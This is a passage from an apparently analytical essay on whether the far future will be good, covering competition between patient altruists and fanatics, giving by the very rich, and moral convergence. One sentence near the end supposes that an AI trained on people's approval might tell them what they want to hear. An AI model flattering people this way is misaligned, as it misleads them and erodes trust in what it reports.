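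Christiano's own premise supports the same conclusion. If the aims of people who plan well make no difference to how they fare in competition, then competition can't favour patient altruists over other patient people. Suppose altruists own 1% of all wealth, other patient people own 4%, and impatient people own the remaining 95%. As the impatient people's share shrinks towards zero, the altruists' share rises towards a fifth, but no higher. In general, if altruists start with a share *a* and all patient people together start with *p*, the altruists' share approaches *a*/*p*.

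An increase from 1% to 20% would make a big difference. To account for most of the value, altruists would need a *k* (their value per unit of resources relative to other people's) above only 4 instead of 99. If *k* is 99 and nobody trades, the value of the future rises from about 0.02 to about 0.21. This is ten times better but still well short of mostly great. Nobody has measured *p*, however. If nearly all patient people are altruists, the altruists will eventually own nearly everything, but if most patient people are founding dynasties or defending creeds, the altruists may gain very little. (Christiano is more hopeful because he expects humanity's long-term preferences to be fairly close to his own.)

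Attitudes to risk could also separate altruists from their rivals. Someone with linear preferences will accept any gamble that increases her expected wealth. Suppose an investment is equally likely to triple her money or lose all of it. On average she ends up with 1.5 times what she put in, so she stakes everything every time she gets the chance. After ten rounds she has one chance in 1,024 of still owning anything. Investors who risk only part of their wealth each time will usually outlast her. Altruists with the same aims can avoid this problem by pooling their winnings after each round. If a thousand of them take separate gambles each time, their combined wealth will grow by about half per round, and after ten rounds they will have about 58 times what they started with. But pooling won't help if they all bet on the same technology or the same country.

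### When a rival spreads faster

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford 2024) tests Christiano's argument with a model of how values spread. Crawford wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with preventing suffering in the far future. In the model, "aligned longtermists" care about the long run and roughly share Christiano's values. "Fanatics" also care strongly about the future, but they want a world Christiano would hate. Everyone else is a "shorttermist".

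The model uses the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory. If *x*ᵢ is a group's share of the population and *f*ᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, whether through births or persuasion, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *f̄* is the average rate for the whole population. A group's share rises while it spreads faster than average and falls while it spreads more slowly.

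If the population contains only aligned longtermists and shorttermists, whichever group always spreads faster will eventually make up almost all of it. Crawford starts the aligned longtermists at 1% and gives them a rate advantage of 0.1. By his equation, they have only about 2% after 7 periods and reach 5% after about 16.5, but he mistakenly says they reach 5% within 7. His figures for an advantage of 0.5 are right: they pass 10% within 5 periods and reach 60% after 10. The mistake does not change which group eventually dominates, but if a period is a decade, reaching 5% takes about 165 years instead of 70.

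Adding fanatics changes which group comes to dominate. Crawford gives aligned longtermists a growth rate of 1.5, fanatics 1.8 and shorttermists 1. The aligned start with 1% of the population and the fanatics with 0.2%. Both groups at first grow at the expense of the shorttermists, but the fanatics overtake the aligned after about 5.4 periods. The aligned share peaks at about 20% around period 8.4, when the fanatics already have half, and falls back to about 1% by period 20. Starting with fewer fanatics would only delay this. If they began as one person in a million, they would overtake the aligned after about 31 periods.

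Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else forever, and gives an example in which aligned longtermists win despite never being the fastest. They start with 5% of the population and spread at a constant rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each and take turns spreading at a rate of 2, while the other nine spread at 0.8. Some fanatical group is spreading faster than the aligned longtermists in every period, but each fanatical group's average rate is only 0.92. After every group has had one turn, the aligned longtermists make up about 95% of the population. A group's average rate over the long run therefore matters more than its peak rate.

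Crawford points to the Crusades and the Inquisitions, Nazism in the 1930s and 1940s, and Maoism in the 1960s and 1970s as evidence that fanatical movements spread fast when people are afraid and want a strong group identity. Nazi Germany lost a world war and Maoism faded after Mao died, so both look more like temporary surges than steady growth. The Crusades and the Inquisitions are harder to dismiss as temporary because they went on for centuries.

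Influence also depends on more than numbers. Aligned longtermists may have better judgement and be more willing to compromise, so each might achieve more. But fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence critics, and don't need a large following to do so. Crawford concludes that we have no principled way to assign probabilities to how fast each group will spread over the long run, so we shouldn't be confident that people with good values will win.

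### Can good values survive competition?

Christiano also assumes that altruists can compete without giving up their altruism. Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), and Joe Carlsmith, in *Can goodness compete?*, worry that competition may remove what we value. For example, suppose two societies each own half of all wealth and earn 5% a year. One spends a tenth of its returns on making its members happy, so its wealth grows by 4.5% a year. The other reinvests everything and leaves its workers joyless. After about 960 years, the happy society owns only 1% of the wealth.

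Carl Shulman replies to this worry in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). Altruists could keep up by acting like Christiano's settler, who invests as much as her rivals until the race is over and only then spends on happiness. If the race for the stars takes a million years and the stars then provide energy for another ten billion, waiting uses up about 0.01% of the time available, which she would hardly mind unless she were too impatient to bear the delay.

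This works only if the race ends. Once people have claimed every star within reach, growth through settlement stops, and owners who can defend their stars with few resources can use the rest for other things. But the race could continue indefinitely if any society that stopped arming would always be in danger of attack. Forethought lists this kind of trap among the things that could prevent a good future. Even if nearly everyone held the same moral view, competition could still determine what happened, because no group could safely act on that view alone.

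The altruists must also keep their original values while they compete. A society that rewards only growth for a million years may come to value growth for its own sake, just as a foundation's staff can drift from its founder's aims. Technology that can copy values exactly would prevent this, and both Shulman's reply and Christiano's argument depend on it.

If ordinary people can't be made to care about the distant future, Hanson suggests freeing some organisations from tight human control and letting selection favour those that take the best long views. He admits to hesitating about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living humans, but fears that otherwise nobody will look after the future. He thinks it would be "wonderfully good" just for someone not to neglect it. A total utilitarian should want more than that, because an organisation that takes a very long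 view could carefully manage a billion galaxies for the sake of its own growth and leave no one to enjoy the result.

### Selection may run out of time

If decisions made this century determine how people divide up the stars, patient people will have had little time to increase their share of wealth. In the example where their wealth grows by 5% a year and everyone else's by 4%, a group that starts with 1% of all wealth has only about 2.6% after a century. To own half of all wealth within 50 years, the group would have to grow its wealth by 14% a year while everyone else's grew by 4%.

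Patient people gain a larger share of wealth because others spend more of theirs, so faster economic growth might help them, but only if that spending rises with returns. Suppose AI raises returns from 5% to 50% a year. If impatient people continue to spend a fifth of their returns, their wealth grows by 40% a year, and the patient group goes from 1% of all wealth to half in about 67 years. But if impatient people spend only 1% of their wealth each year, as they did when returns were 5%, their wealth grows by 49% a year, and the patient group needs almost 690 years, longer than it would have at 5% returns.

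Forethought suggests that patient people could gain power over the far future much faster by trading than by saving. Someone who discounts the future by 4% a year would value a star delivered in a thousand years at about 10⁻¹⁷ of a star today, so they should be willing to sell it for almost nothing. Patient people could buy most of the far future's resources while they still owned few of today's, as long as sellers had clear rights to what they sold and later generations honoured the contracts.

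Aligned longtermists may also be slow to act when it matters most. Crawford expects them to hesitate before taking drastic or irreversible action, because they care about the stakes, know the consequences are uncertain, and doubt that their present values are the ones they would hold after reflection. People with short-term aims have fewer such doubts and can still change the distant future by accident. Crawford's example is Donald Trump, whom he considers a shorttermist, taking the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. Hesitation does little harm while a group is saving, but much more if others are writing a constitution for the galaxy. However, a hesitant group is also less likely to lock in a terrible mistake of its own.

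An early lock-in could in principle protect altruists from rivals who spread faster. In the example with fanatics, the aligned longtermists outnumber the fanatics until about period 5.4, so a lock-in before then would be better for them than one at period 20. But at that point they are still only about 11% of the population. If influence were proportional to numbers, the remaining shorttermists would have most of it. To lock in their own values, the aligned would have to get ahead of everyone else, and Crawford doubts that such cautious people would do so. Even if they succeeded, they might later discover that they had locked in the wrong values.

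## Will people spend more on others as they grow very rich?

Patient altruists may have too little time to outgrow everyone else, but spending on others could also rise because people give more as they get richer. Most people want things for themselves and also care, at least a little, about others. Forethought expects that after advanced AI automates the economy, the people who decide how society goes will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Once they had bought nearly everything they wanted for themselves, they might spend the rest on others, even if they were no kinder than before.

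### How a weak preference can take over a budget

Suppose a woman's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.0005*g*,

where *x* is the number of dollars she spends on herself and *g* the number she spends on others. Economists call this kind of function quasilinear, because one part levels off and the other is linear. Another dollar spent on herself adds 1/(2√*x*), which shrinks as *x* grows, while another dollar spent on others always adds 0.0005. She spends on herself until the two are equal, which happens when √*x* is 1,000 and *x* is $1 million.

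With a budget of $100,000, she gives nothing, because spending her last dollar on herself is worth about three times as much to her as giving it away. She would look completely selfish to an observer. With $2 million she gives away half, and with $1 billion she gives away 99.9%.

If she cared a tenth as much about others, she would stop spending on herself at $100 million, and would still give away 90% of her money if she had $1 billion. If she cared a thousandth as much, she would stop at $1 trillion. However little she cares about others, she would give away nearly all her money if she had enough of it.

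The amount given away depends on how many people share the wealth. If one such person owned $10 trillion, she would give away all but $1 million. If ten million of them owned $1 million each, they would give nothing, unless they found a way to pay jointly for things they all valued.

Her concern for others also has to be linear, or at least to level off much more slowly than her concern for herself. If her satisfaction is instead √*x* + 0.25√*g*, she spends a sixteenth as much on others as on herself, or about 6% of her budget, however rich she becomes. Someone who wants to restore the cathedral in her home town may be like this, since more money does little for the cathedral once the roof is repaired.

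### Selfish wants that never run out

The argument fails if people also have selfish wants that don't saturate. Suppose the woman can pay for copies of herself, and values each dollar spent on them at 0.0006. She then spends about $694,000 on ordinary comforts and the rest on copies, and gives nothing to others whether she has $2 million or $2 trillion. If she valued each dollar spent on copies at 0.0004 instead, she would make none and give away everything above $1 million. When two preferences are both linear, all the leftover money goes to the stronger one, even if it is only slightly stronger.

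Forethought gives other examples besides copies. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. Someone else might want ever more shrines to himself, knowing that they benefit nobody else. People may also want to outdo each other. If two rivals each want the larger galactic-scale artwork, no amount of wealth will satisfy both.

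Forethought therefore accepts only part of the abundance argument. Very rich people will probably spend most of their resources on whichever of their wants saturates most slowly. That could be a wish to help others, but it could also be a selfish want or loyalty to an ideology that does no good. Nobody knows how common linear selfish wants will be, because people can't yet buy things like copies of themselves or an extra thousand years of life.

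### What rich people give now

Forethought estimates that today's billionaires could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, assuming a 5% real return on their $16 trillion, but that they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that return. If most people resembled the woman in the first example, billionaires would already be giving away nearly everything.

Total billionaire giving is hard to measure, so in a footnote to Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate it from the giving of everyone who owns more than $30 million. That group gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of the group's wealth, so they would have given $40–50 billion if they gave in proportion to their wealth.

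The 6% figure may make billionaires look less generous than they are, because they probably reinvest most of their returns. Philanthropy may be 20–50% of the money they spend or give away. They might also give away much of the reinvested money later, perhaps when they die. Fortune (2026) reports that bequests were the fastest-growing category of American giving in 2025. A single year's giving figures could therefore miss some of the largest gifts, though heirs may also keep the money.

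Ordinary households give nearly the same share of their income at every income level. Meer and Priday (2020), in *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions*, used survey data collected from the same 10,665 American households every other year from 2000 to 2016. Priday reports in EconoFact that average giving ranged from 1.44% to 2.01% of income across the income groups. The sample covers roughly 99% of the population by income, so we can learn little from it about the very richest.

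Other researchers get different results. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* analysed surveys with up to 37,136 participants and found that people of higher social class gave a larger percentage of their income. Many American studies have found a U-shape, in which poor and rich households give larger shares of their income than the middle class, but *The U-Shaped Charitable-Giving Curve* (2024) notes that scholars still debate whether the pattern is real. Part of the U-shape comes from measuring income instead of wealth. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The U-Shaped Giving Profile Explained*, about 40% of the low-income people who tithe are retirees with substantial savings.

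Comparisons by wealth are rarer. Bank of America (2025) studied American households with a net worth of at least $1 million or an income of at least $200,000 (InvestmentNews, *Affluent Americans are leading the way in philanthropy, finds BofA study*, 2025). It found that 81% of them gave to charity in 2024, down from 91% in 2015, and that the donors gave an average of $33,219. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fewer Rich Donors Gave Last Year While Young Donors Gained Ground* (2025) reports that 73% of the households with a net worth below $1 million gave, compared with 87% of those with $5 million or more. The richer households gave nearly three times as much on average, but they owned at least five times as much, so they gave a smaller share of their wealth.

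Richer countries don't seem more generous either. Hilborn Charity eNews' *People in Wealthy Countries Donate Significantly Less than Low-Income Countries* describes a Charities Aid Foundation survey of more than 50,000 people in 101 countries. People in low-income countries gave 1.45% of their income, about twice the share in high-income countries. This is weak evidence about the effect of wealth, because countries also differ in religion, taxes and how much the state does for the poor.

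### What people do with a windfall

Rich and poor people may differ in ways besides money. For example, someone who loves accumulating wealth is more likely to become a billionaire and less likely to give the money away. Lotteries help separate the effect of money from that of character, because chance decides who becomes richer.

The best evidence for the abundance argument is *Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving* (Geys and Sørensen, 2025), which used the random timing and size of Norwegian lottery wins between 1993 and 2021. Small wins had no meaningful effect on giving. After winning more than $10,000, people were more likely to donate and gave larger amounts, and those who donated gave a larger share of their annual income. The increase lasted for years. Geys and Sørensen suggest that winners treat a large prize as a long-term addition to their income. If so, some winners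 may be giving the same share of their total resources, including the prize, even though they give a larger share of their annual income.

A housing lottery in Ethiopia had a much weaker effect on giving. Kotsadam and Somville (2024), in *Wealth and Charitable Giving*, offered winners and losers the chance to donate to charity. The winners had become far wealthier but were no more likely to donate. They gave slightly larger amounts, but no more in proportion to their income. It is harder to give away part of a home than part of a sum of cash, so this experiment may understate how much the same people would give if they had won cash.

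In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021) asked people to commit a fraction of a lottery prize to charity before the draw. The prize was €5, €100 or €1,000, with about 170 people in each group. People promised more money when the prize was larger, but a smaller fraction of it. They still promised about 20% of the €1,000 prize, which was worth roughly a month's salary for people their age. Many participants in experiments with small prizes give away everything, but this behaviour disappeared at the higher stakes, so we shouldn't expect them to do the same with a fortune.

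People may also treat a windfall differently from money they have worked for. *The Bonus-Income Donation Norm* (2019) found that only bonuses increased donations in an experiment that randomly varied both bonuses and earned income. If the owners of AI companies believe they have earned their wealth, lottery winners' donations may be a poor guide to theirs.

### Giving a fixed fraction

Much of this evidence fits the simple rule that people give a roughly fixed fraction of what they have. Forethought suggests in its 2026 essay that people today typically behave as if they followed this rule, regardless of how much good their gifts do. When they learn that some charities do vastly more good per dollar than others, they very rarely shift money from their own projects to charity.

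Pay seems to work in a similar way. Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2015), in *Sharing One's Fortune*, paid people by the piece to enter data over four one-hour sessions. From the second session on, they paid a randomly chosen half of the participants a higher rate, without drawing attention to the random assignment. At the end, they asked everyone whether they wanted to donate part of their earnings. Donors in both groups gave the same share of their earnings, but the better-paid participants were less likely to donate, so their group was, if anything, less generous overall.

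Forethought models a person who follows the rule as two agents who bargain over a single budget. One cares only about her private projects, and the other only about things that everyone values. The result is that she maximizes ln *x* + 0.064 ln *g*, where *x* is what she spends on her private projects and *g* is what she gives, so she gives about 6% at any level of wealth. If charities became a thousand times more effective, *g* would become 1,000*g* in the formula. That adds a constant to her satisfaction but doesn't change the best way to divide her money, so she would still give about 6%.

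The woman with the cathedral also gives about 6% at any level of wealth, but she would give more if her money achieved more. If each dollar did four times as much, she would give 20%. Researchers can't distinguish these two people using data on how giving changes with wealth. They would need to see how people respond when the same gift achieves more.

This table compares the share of her budget that a person gives under a fixed 6% rule with the share she gives in the earlier examples:

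| Budget | √*x* + 0.0005*g* | The same, with copies worth 0.0006 a dollar | Fixed 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| $2 million | 50% | 0% | 6% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 0% | 6% |
| $1 trillion | 99.9999% | 0% | 6% |

People who give a fixed fraction will give less than they would if the abundance argument were right, but new ways to spend money on themselves won't reduce that fraction. Someone who follows a rule of giving 6% will still give 6% after it becomes possible to pay for copies of herself.

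### From billionaires to the owners of galaxies

Billionaires who give away 6% of their income today might still give away nearly all of it if they became much richer. Suppose a man receives $250 million a year, gives away $15 million and keeps $235 million. He may be following a rule of giving 6%, or he may have a quasilinear preference, meaning here that he wants $235 million a year for himself and gives away anything beyond that. In the second case, he would give away more than half of a $500 million income and 99.9% of a $250 billion income.

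Evidence from less wealthy people makes the second explanation less likely. If everyone had a point like this, most people would give nothing until they reached it and then give rapidly increasing shares of their income. Because the point would differ from person to person, the average share would rise more smoothly, but it should still rise clearly with income. Meer and Priday found that it hardly rises at all. However, none of these studies covers an increase in wealth close to a millionfold, and a preference too weak to notice at ordinary incomes could still dominate after an increase that large.

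Today's billionaires may give money away partly because they have run out of things they would rather buy. They can't, for example, buy an extra thousand years of life. Forethought expects advanced technology to create more ways to spend selfishly, which is one reason it treats the 6% figure as weak evidence against the abundance argument. But billionaires are an unusual group. If nearly everyone became rich, we would need to know what ordinary people do with a fortune, and the Norwegian results on that are a little more encouraging.

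Suppose people keep giving 6% and use it as well as altruists could, while the other 94% does 1/99 as much good per unit of resources (a *k* of 99). The value of the future is then about 0.07, and the gifts account for 86% of it. But people give for many reasons besides impartial value. Among affluent American donors in 2024, 79% supported their local communities, according to Family Wealth Report's *Affluent US Citizens Give More, Volunteer More, But Participation Slips*. Religious organisations received 39% of the money these donors gave, basic needs 16% and higher education 14%. Fortune (2026) reports that education and "public-society benefit", two categories it associates with wealthier donors, grew fastest in 2025. The second includes donor-advised funds, which are accounts where donors invest money they have set aside for charity.

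If only a tenth of all gifts did as much good as altruists could do, and the rest did no more good than selfish spending, the value of the future would fall from 0.07 to about 0.016. Which gifts belong in that tenth is a moral question. A devout donor, for example, might choose gifts to churches.

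## Will future altruists agree on what is good?

A devout donor and a total utilitarian might each give away nearly everything they own and think the other's gifts were mostly wasted. So even if generous people come to control most of the world's resources, the altruism route depends on what those people believe is good.

Christiano expects altruists to disagree, though not badly enough to ruin the future. He thinks that, apart from what people want for themselves in the near term, their desires look much like the moral views they profess. He therefore estimates that a bargained mixture of people's long-term values would be only about ten times worse than his own.

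### Christiano's factor of ten

As part of his case, he predicts that other people's values will lead them to reflect on what they want and revise it, and that they will end up wanting fairly similar things. He admits that he has mostly observed academics and intellectuals, who may be unusual.

The rest of his case concerns the standard he judges by. He accepts that all his values are accidents, but he would rather keep those he holds because he is human than those that come from his childhood, and he would least like to keep any that depend on his current blood sugar. He also feels that he should support what his peers want if they would do the same for him. Both attitudes make him think better of a future shaped by other people, even if nobody else changes their mind.

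For example, suppose half of a woman's values come from her upbringing and half from human nature. Other people's plans would satisfy 10% of the values from her upbringing and 60% of the rest. If she weighs the halves equally, the future scores 35% by her values. If she gives her upbringing only a fifth of the weight, the future scores 50%. Giving her upbringing less weight is reasonable if she really cares less about those values, but someone who thinks his parents taught him the truth has no reason to do the same.

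Forethought reports a similar hope among people who commented on its argument. They expected that after reflection they would still want others to get what those others want, especially people who resemble them now. Forethought replies that everyone may change enormously during so much reflection, so their expectation could be like a six-year-old's confidence that she and her classmate will be best friends forever.

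In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call widespread agreement "pretty unlikely". Yet MacAskill's numbers are close to Christiano's. If a future run entirely on Christiano's values would score 1, a future ten times worse would score 0.1, the top of MacAskill's range of 5–10%. Christiano calls a tenfold loss modest because he is comparing it with much larger losses, whereas by MacAskill's standard it would mean missing 90% of what was possible.

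### Three conditions for convergence

In its strongest form, the altruism route requires what Forethought calls widespread, accurate and motivational convergence: most people with power must arrive at the correct moral view and want to act on it. Each condition can fail while the others hold. Everyone might act on the same mistaken moral view. People might know that they ought to fill distant galaxies with happy people, but keep the galaxies for themselves. Or only a few people might find the right view and act on it, and they would have to trade with the majority to get what they could.

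If all three conditions hold, it hardly matters who is in charge. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

Forethought's conditions require that people be motivated, at least in part, by a desire to do whatever is best. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. Wanting it *de re* means wanting a particular thing that one happens to believe is best. Suppose Alice spends her life fighting poverty and believes that nothing would do more good. She wants the good *de dicto* if she would switch on learning that something else would do more, and *de re* if she would carry on as before.

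Many philosophers think a good person helps a friend because she cares about the friend, and that caring about goodness as such is a kind of fetish. Forethought replies that if a good future is a narrow target, people are unlikely to hit it unless some of them aim at it. Alice can still love her friends, as long as she is also willing to learn that she has been wrong about what matters.

Few people seem to have this attitude now. Forethought thinks people want more of the things they like, including their own power. They don't act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn more.

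### What people already agree on

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But this may not mean that people share the same basic values and only need better information.

Forethought argues that this agreement is mostly about means. A hedonist wants to cure diseases because illness hurts, while someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants would cure them because illness frustrates people's plans. They can work together until there are no diseases left to cure, but then the hedonist may try to create lives of undifferentiated bliss, in which people have hardly any wishes to satisfy. Suppose both give 10 points to a cure, and a life of pure bliss is worth another 1,000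 to the hedonist and nothing to the other. They agree completely while the cure is the only option, but once bliss is also possible, the cure makes up only about 1% of what the hedonist could gain.

Some present agreement may also result from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pushed hard against it. In 1890, the Church's president announced a revelation prohibiting plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it began as a response to the government's threats. We can't assume that people would agree as much if they could dissent without being punished.

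People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may have had little chance to diverge. Two walkers who leave the same spot will be close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will put them far apart. In a footnote, Forethought models reflection as a random walk in two dimensions. The expected distance between two people's views then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. When a reader objected that the choice of two dimensions was unmotivated, Moorhouse agreed that he had chosen two to suit the diagram, and added that views would separate even faster in more dimensions.

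The more important assumption is that nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose each view wanders but also moves 1% of the way towards a common point every year. After ten years, the pull would have reduced the distance between two views by less than 5%, which nobody could detect in practice. After 10,000 years, views without the pull would be about 32 times as far apart as they were after ten years, while views with it would be only about 2.3 times as far apart. So we can learn almost nothing about whether such a pull exists from the little reflection people have done.

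New knowledge can make people's values diverge as well as converge. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) suggests that most moral progress follows from scientific progress, which gives people better concepts for expressing their values. But people who start out very similar may adapt to the same discovery differently. If two religious sisters lose their faith, one may conclude that only happiness matters and the other that nature is sacred. The essay's examples of such changes in belief include coming to think that consciousness is an illusion or that there are many universes.

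### Have moral views been converging?

The past few centuries seem to offer better evidence for convergence. Most countries have abolished slavery, given women more rights and adopted at least the language of democracy. Forethought points out that most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago. It also cites the World Values Survey, which finds that people move from "traditional" towards "secular-rational" values, and from concern with survival towards self-expression, as their societies industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge work.

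*Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), a newer study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, complicates this. According to Forethought, it found that the gap in values between Western countries and the rest of the world had grown over about 40 years. The gap grew most on "emancipative" values, which concern issues such as homosexuality, divorce, abortion, euthanasia and obedience in children. Support for these values rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. Forethought says it has not vetted the study, and warns that the result may depend on which values researchers count and how they weight them.

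These findings can both be true. If every society moves in the same direction as it gets richer, but some start earlier or move faster, the gap between them can widen for decades before it closes. However, falling support would not fit this explanation. Neither survey covers the questions that would matter most in a galaxy full of digital minds, such as how many of them to create.

Even if people's values really do converge, they might not converge on the truth. We learned our values from the societies that were moving towards them, so history would seem to us to have moved in the right direction whether or not it had. Forethought compares this to standing on a beach at sunset, where each person sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them.

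Forethought offers several explanations of past convergence that give little hope of convergence in the future. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, different values might have spread. Liberal values may have spread because they help an economy that needs educated workers, and if so, they could lose their advantage once machines do the work. Countries may also have conformed to avoid war and make trade easier.

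In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, the reader OscarD gave two reasons to be more hopeful. First, people may have more time and energy to think about ethics as they become richer and happier. Second, although most people do only what polite society requires, a few actively look for what is good, and their steady influence slowly changes other people's views.

Moorhouse replied that very rich people have plenty of free time, but they could spend it on many things other than thinking about ethics. He accepted the point about persuasion if better views are also more persuasive, but worried that bad ideas might spread more easily. OscarD answered that even if true ideas spread no more easily than false ones on average, people searching for the truth would still shift opinion somewhat towards it. He thought the real danger was that the truth might be so complicated that simpler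 ideas would win out, though a simpler idea might also be a good approximation of the truth.

A small advantage would take a long time to matter. If the correct view starts with 1% of people and the ratio of its supporters to everyone else grows by 1% in each generation, it will take about 460 generations, or nearly 14,000 years at 30 years each, to reach half of them. A fanatical movement that spread faster could overtake it long before then.

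### If there is a moral truth

Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about everything except morality. He notes that many philosophers have argued that such disagreements, if they exist, would refute moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. But *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that people can agree about whether moral views will converge without agreeing about realism. Someone who rejects moral facts may still expect all humans to arrive at the same ideals, and a realist may expect people to argue forever about which values are true.

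Forethought therefore considers both possibilities. If realism is true, it expects more people to come to believe the correct view, but fewer to be motivated to follow it. The truth need not be close to what people already want, and it would probably strike most of them as weird or even alien.

How much this matters depends partly on whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. Internalists think they do, so anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong is at least somewhat more reluctant to steal. If internalists are right, people may avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices, just as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think someone can believe stealing is wrong and feel no reluctance to steal. If externalists are right, everyone might learn the moral truth and still not change their behavior, just as some people agree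 that they should give to charity but never do.

The internalist half of this argument is weaker. To avoid an unwelcome truth, people have to suspect what it is, and children learn most of their morality before they can refuse it. Once a few people had accepted the truth, they would have a reason to teach it to everyone else's children. The externalist half is harder to answer, though Forethought allows that on some strong forms of realism, reflection might create a desire to do what is best.

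Neither problem should trouble someone who already wants the good *de dicto*. She wants to know the truth however strange it is, and will act on it once she does. If realism is true and people can discover the moral facts, such altruists should end up agreeing with each other. The altruism route would then depend mainly on how many there were and how much power they had. Relying on them is much more promising than relying on convergence among people in general, who may never have wanted to do what is best.

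Agreement still requires somebody to discover the facts. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) warns that some normative claims "evade fact-based analysis". Forethought quotes Bostrom's suggestion that human brains may be bad at philosophy, so that our best philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. Superintelligent AI might do much better. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* gives some weight to the hope that people will defer to such systems, but puts the odds of a near-best future at about one in ten.

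In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse sees no strong reason why AI systems could not reason about morality as people do. But a skill is much easier to train when there are many agreed answers to check against, and people don't agree on what good moral reasoning looks like. A system trained on people's approval might learn to tell them what they want to hear, which could make them more confident in their views without bringing them closer to agreement.

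### If there is no moral truth

For the case where there are no moral facts, Forethought focuses on subjectivism, the view that what is better depends on what someone prefers. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. People would then converge on the right view only if everyone came to share your present preferences, including your wish that you in particular should not starve, and that won't happen.

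A more promising version defines the better outcome as the one you would prefer after ideal reflection. If there were a single correct way to reflect, everyone who followed it might reach similar conclusions. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything about morality is objectively correct, and the same doubt applies to any supposedly correct way of reflecting. If everyone instead reflects in their own way, Forethought thinks they will face too many "free parameters" (choices that neither logic nor facts can settle) to make them all alike.

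Two people who both become classical utilitarians will agree that only happiness matters and that more of it is always better. They will still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences are best. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If there are no moral facts, nothing about these experiences determines how to rank them.

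The two utilitarians could try to reach agreement by looking for whatever experiences attract people most. Forethought considers this idea interesting but insufficient, because people often value experiences that don't attract them, such as leaving their comfort zone, and enjoy things that would be unpleasant in other circumstances, such as intense exercise or sad films. A hedonist could still adopt attraction as her standard, but other people could reasonably refuse to, so the two utilitarians could still disagree.

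A shared history might also lead people to agree about what is good. Societies with quite different aims have found that they need to punish theft and reward honesty. But much of this is again agreement about means, and two societies with identical laws against theft could still have completely different plans for how to use space.

Forethought finds it more plausible that there will be either broad convergence or almost none than that humans will converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems, as many people expect. It thinks human nature is too weak a guide to settle every free parameter. If people do converge, something else must be drawing them together, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, or a goodness in experiences that anyone who has them will recognise. That could lead aliens and AI systems to the same view. This argument assumes that the target is narrow.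 If rough agreement were enough for a very good future, people's common biology might well provide it.

### Whose reflection counts?

An altruist who wants to act on her considered views also has to decide how to form them. A year in a monastery could leave her with different values than a year arguing with philosophers, and neither set is obviously the one she "really" holds. She has to choose how much to trust her first intuitions, how much weight to give simplicity in a theory, and how far she is willing to move from her starting views. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), to which Forethought refers readers, argues along these lines at length.

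She will still have to make this choice herself, however much computing power she has. Forethought expects each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years. If nine tenths of her simulated selves become hedonists and the rest decide that nature matters more than happiness, she can follow the majority, divide her resources between the two views, or start again with different rules. Another altruist with the same results might choose differently.

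Many people won't want to act on the views they would reach after long reflection. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You may suspect that after years of reflection you would no longer give your partner's interests special weight, but most people with that suspicion would still buy the present. The reflective self may also seem alien and undesirable, and Forethought cites Carlsmith's discussion of an idealised self he calls "Galaxy Joe". Explaining the arguments may not help, since a conclusion that takes a million years to reach might be as hard to convey as online privacy would be to a Sumerian priest.

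Others will reflect only within limits. An environmentalist might ask her advisers how best to protect nature, but never whether nature deserves protection. Politicians already do something similar when they choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them only how to act on it.

Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that it is coherent to remain optimistic despite all this. Someone might value whatever is ultimately valuable and trust that the processes guiding the future will find it, or expect those processes to resemble ideal reflection on their own values closely enough. But he also says that people who care about the long-term future already disagree about what it should be like. Some want it to remain recognisably human in its values, while others think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. Both groups want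 to avoid catastrophe, but each might regard the other's ideal as a terrible loss.

### How close do altruists have to be?

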